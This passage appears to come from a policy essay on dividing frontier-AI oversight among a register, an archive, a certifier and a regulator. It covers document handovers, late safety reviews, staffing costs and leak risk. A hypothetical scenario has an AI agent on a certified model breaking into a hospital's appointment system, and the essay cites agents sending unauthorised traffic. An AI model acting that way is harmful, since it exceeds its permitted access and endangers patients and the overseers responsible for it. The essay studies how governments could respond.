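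Mistakes in passing documents between bodies may do more harm than the delay. With five parties, ten different pairs may need to correspond, compared with one pair when a developer deals with a single agency. If each of eight handovers has a 2% chance of carrying an outdated or wrong document, there is a 15% chance that at least one does. The bodies can catch most of these mistakes automatically if every document includes the registration number and the manifest's digest, and each body refuses anything that doesn't match. The developer should also send any change to all the bodies at once, so that nobody can tell the certifier one thing and the regulator another.

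### A missed review deadline

Suppose by 9 June the evaluator has finished testing for biological weapons but not for hacking. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. Khan concludes that the strength of the requirement depends on the evaluator's capacity. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. That system doesn't settle this case, because the model has neither passed nor failed.

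Late reviews would be fairly common if the certifier were short of staff. Two teams that each took six weeks per review could finish about 17 reviews a year. If five developers each released four models a year, about three reviews would miss their deadlines even if the requests arrived evenly. Letting late models through would put those three on the market without a complete review, while holding them back would create a queue that grew by three models a year. Adding a third team would be better than either rule because it would raise capacity to 26 reviews a year.

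In the divided arrangement, the register office can track the deadlines. Its dated receipts show whether the developer delivered the weights late or the certifier started late, and neither can alter the dates. The certifier could have one extension of 15 working days, to 30 June, and the register would publish it. After that, a named official at the regulator would have to allow or refuse the release and give reasons in public. If the official allowed it, the certificate would cover only the tests that the evaluator had finished.

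A single agency could respond faster by moving staff between divisions. But it could also call an unfinished review complete, and nobody outside the agency would have the records to prove otherwise.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest publishing two durations for each new generation of models: how long the developer took to build it, and how long an independent team took to check it. In the example, building took 72 days and checking took 39, which the extension would raise to 60. The comparison is more useful as a warning that the developer may be starting its next model before anyone has dealt with the problems in the current one than as a measure of safety, since a long review can be a bad one. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want developers to announce in advance which checks they must complete before taking the next step.

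### A serious incident after release

Suppose on 15 August an AI agent running on the certified model breaks into a hospital's appointment system. The hospital complains to the developer the next day. A researcher who has seen similar behaviour writes to the certifier, and a worried employee of the developer contacts the register office. Each body has part of the evidence, and none has an obvious reason to act on it.

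Even people in the same company can be slow to connect such signs. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Separate bodies would probably be slower still, as they were before the Three Mile Island accident. One body therefore has to collect every report, and the others should have to forward anything relevant within a day. The regulator is the natural choice in this example because it can also act.

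None of the four functions includes the power to switch off a service. The certifier can suspend its certificate and the register office can warn customers, but the hospital's attacker may keep running. ARI would give senior officials an emergency power for such cases. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Meanwhile, the archive could use the manifest's digest to find the exact model and give investigators a copy.

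Evaluators working inside a developer need to know, before a serious incident occurs, whom to contact. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that their agreements with the developer name the government body that will receive a serious concern if the company's board fails to resolve it. The agreements should also specify when evaluators may contact that body and how they may send it sensitive evidence. Without such terms, an evaluator who contacts a regulator might be breaking the contract.

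The certifier shouldn't lead the investigation, since it may have missed the danger in May. American aviation has a separate body for this, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can criticise the FAA but can't issue rules. A single AI agency would probably handle the first three days better than five bodies, because everyone would know who was in charge, but in the following months it would be investigating a certificate it had issued itself.

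### The case for fewer bodies

Separate bodies make more sense when there are many companies to oversee. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and Belfield expected regulators to concentrate on five to ten companies. One person with a well-designed database could run a register for five companies, so it would not justify a new institution.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries including aviation, nuclear power and accounting. Government bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where there were few firms, the information was sensitive and an accident could hurt outsiders. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. The paper therefore proposes that officials take part directly in the most dangerous tests, while private auditors under public supervision check governance and security. The comparison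 is a good guide to what governments usually do, but it did not measure which systems worked best.

Skilled people are even scarcer than developers. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of government staff for auditing. They scaled staff numbers in other industries to the AI industry's 2024 revenue, a method they admit is rough. Since then revenue has grown far faster than the number of leading developers, so the same method would now give implausibly large figures. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, the American centre's $10 million would pay for only 40 people, and the $100 million in the draft bill would pay for 400. If four separate bodies each needed ten people who understood frontier training, staffing them would use the whole present budget and leave nothing for computers.

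A single agency may also leak less. If each body that holds a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the risk rises from 2% with one body to almost 8% with four. But the four bodies don't all need the same secrets. In the worked example, only the archive and the certifier handle the weights. Separation would have few benefits, and would still have its drawbacks, if every body held every secret.

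The strongest reason to combine functions is clear responsibility. After the hospital incident, the registrar could say that the form was complete, the archive that it had stored what it received, and the certifier that it had tested the version in the manifest, and all three might be right. If one agency did all three jobs, the legislature would at least know whom to summon. As a partial remedy, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording a named person's decision, along with any objections, before anyone acts on it. This would work whether there is one agency or four.

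But if one agency holds all four functions, a single failure can affect them all. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the nominally independent American testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which carries the full Associated Press story. Others fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. If the centre also held the register, the archive and the power to certify, they would all be subject to the same political pressure.

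A middle course is to put separate divisions inside one agency. They could share a secure building, security clearances and expensive chips, but have different heads. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a useful test from NASA, which has a separate team check software that could endanger astronauts. The team must be independent in its technical work, management and budget. An AI agency could apply the same test by giving the head of certification a fixed term and a budget that the head of registration doesn't control.

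The precedents suggest two weaknesses in this plan. The Atomic Energy Commission had separate regulatory staff from 1961, but they reported to the same commissioners as the staff who promoted nuclear power, and Congress eventually decided this separation wasn't enough. The FAA's groups had different tasks and did not share what they knew. An agency with separate divisions would therefore need one shared record that every division must consult and none can rewrite. It should also have no duty to promote the AI industry.

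The divisions would still report to the same minister, so at least one complete set of documents should be kept elsewhere. A national library could run the public register and receive every certificate and report on the day the certifier signs it. It would need a few technical staff but no access to secret weights. The archive could stay in the agency's secure building as long as outside bodies hold enough shares of the key to stop the agency from reading the weights or destroying every copy on its own.
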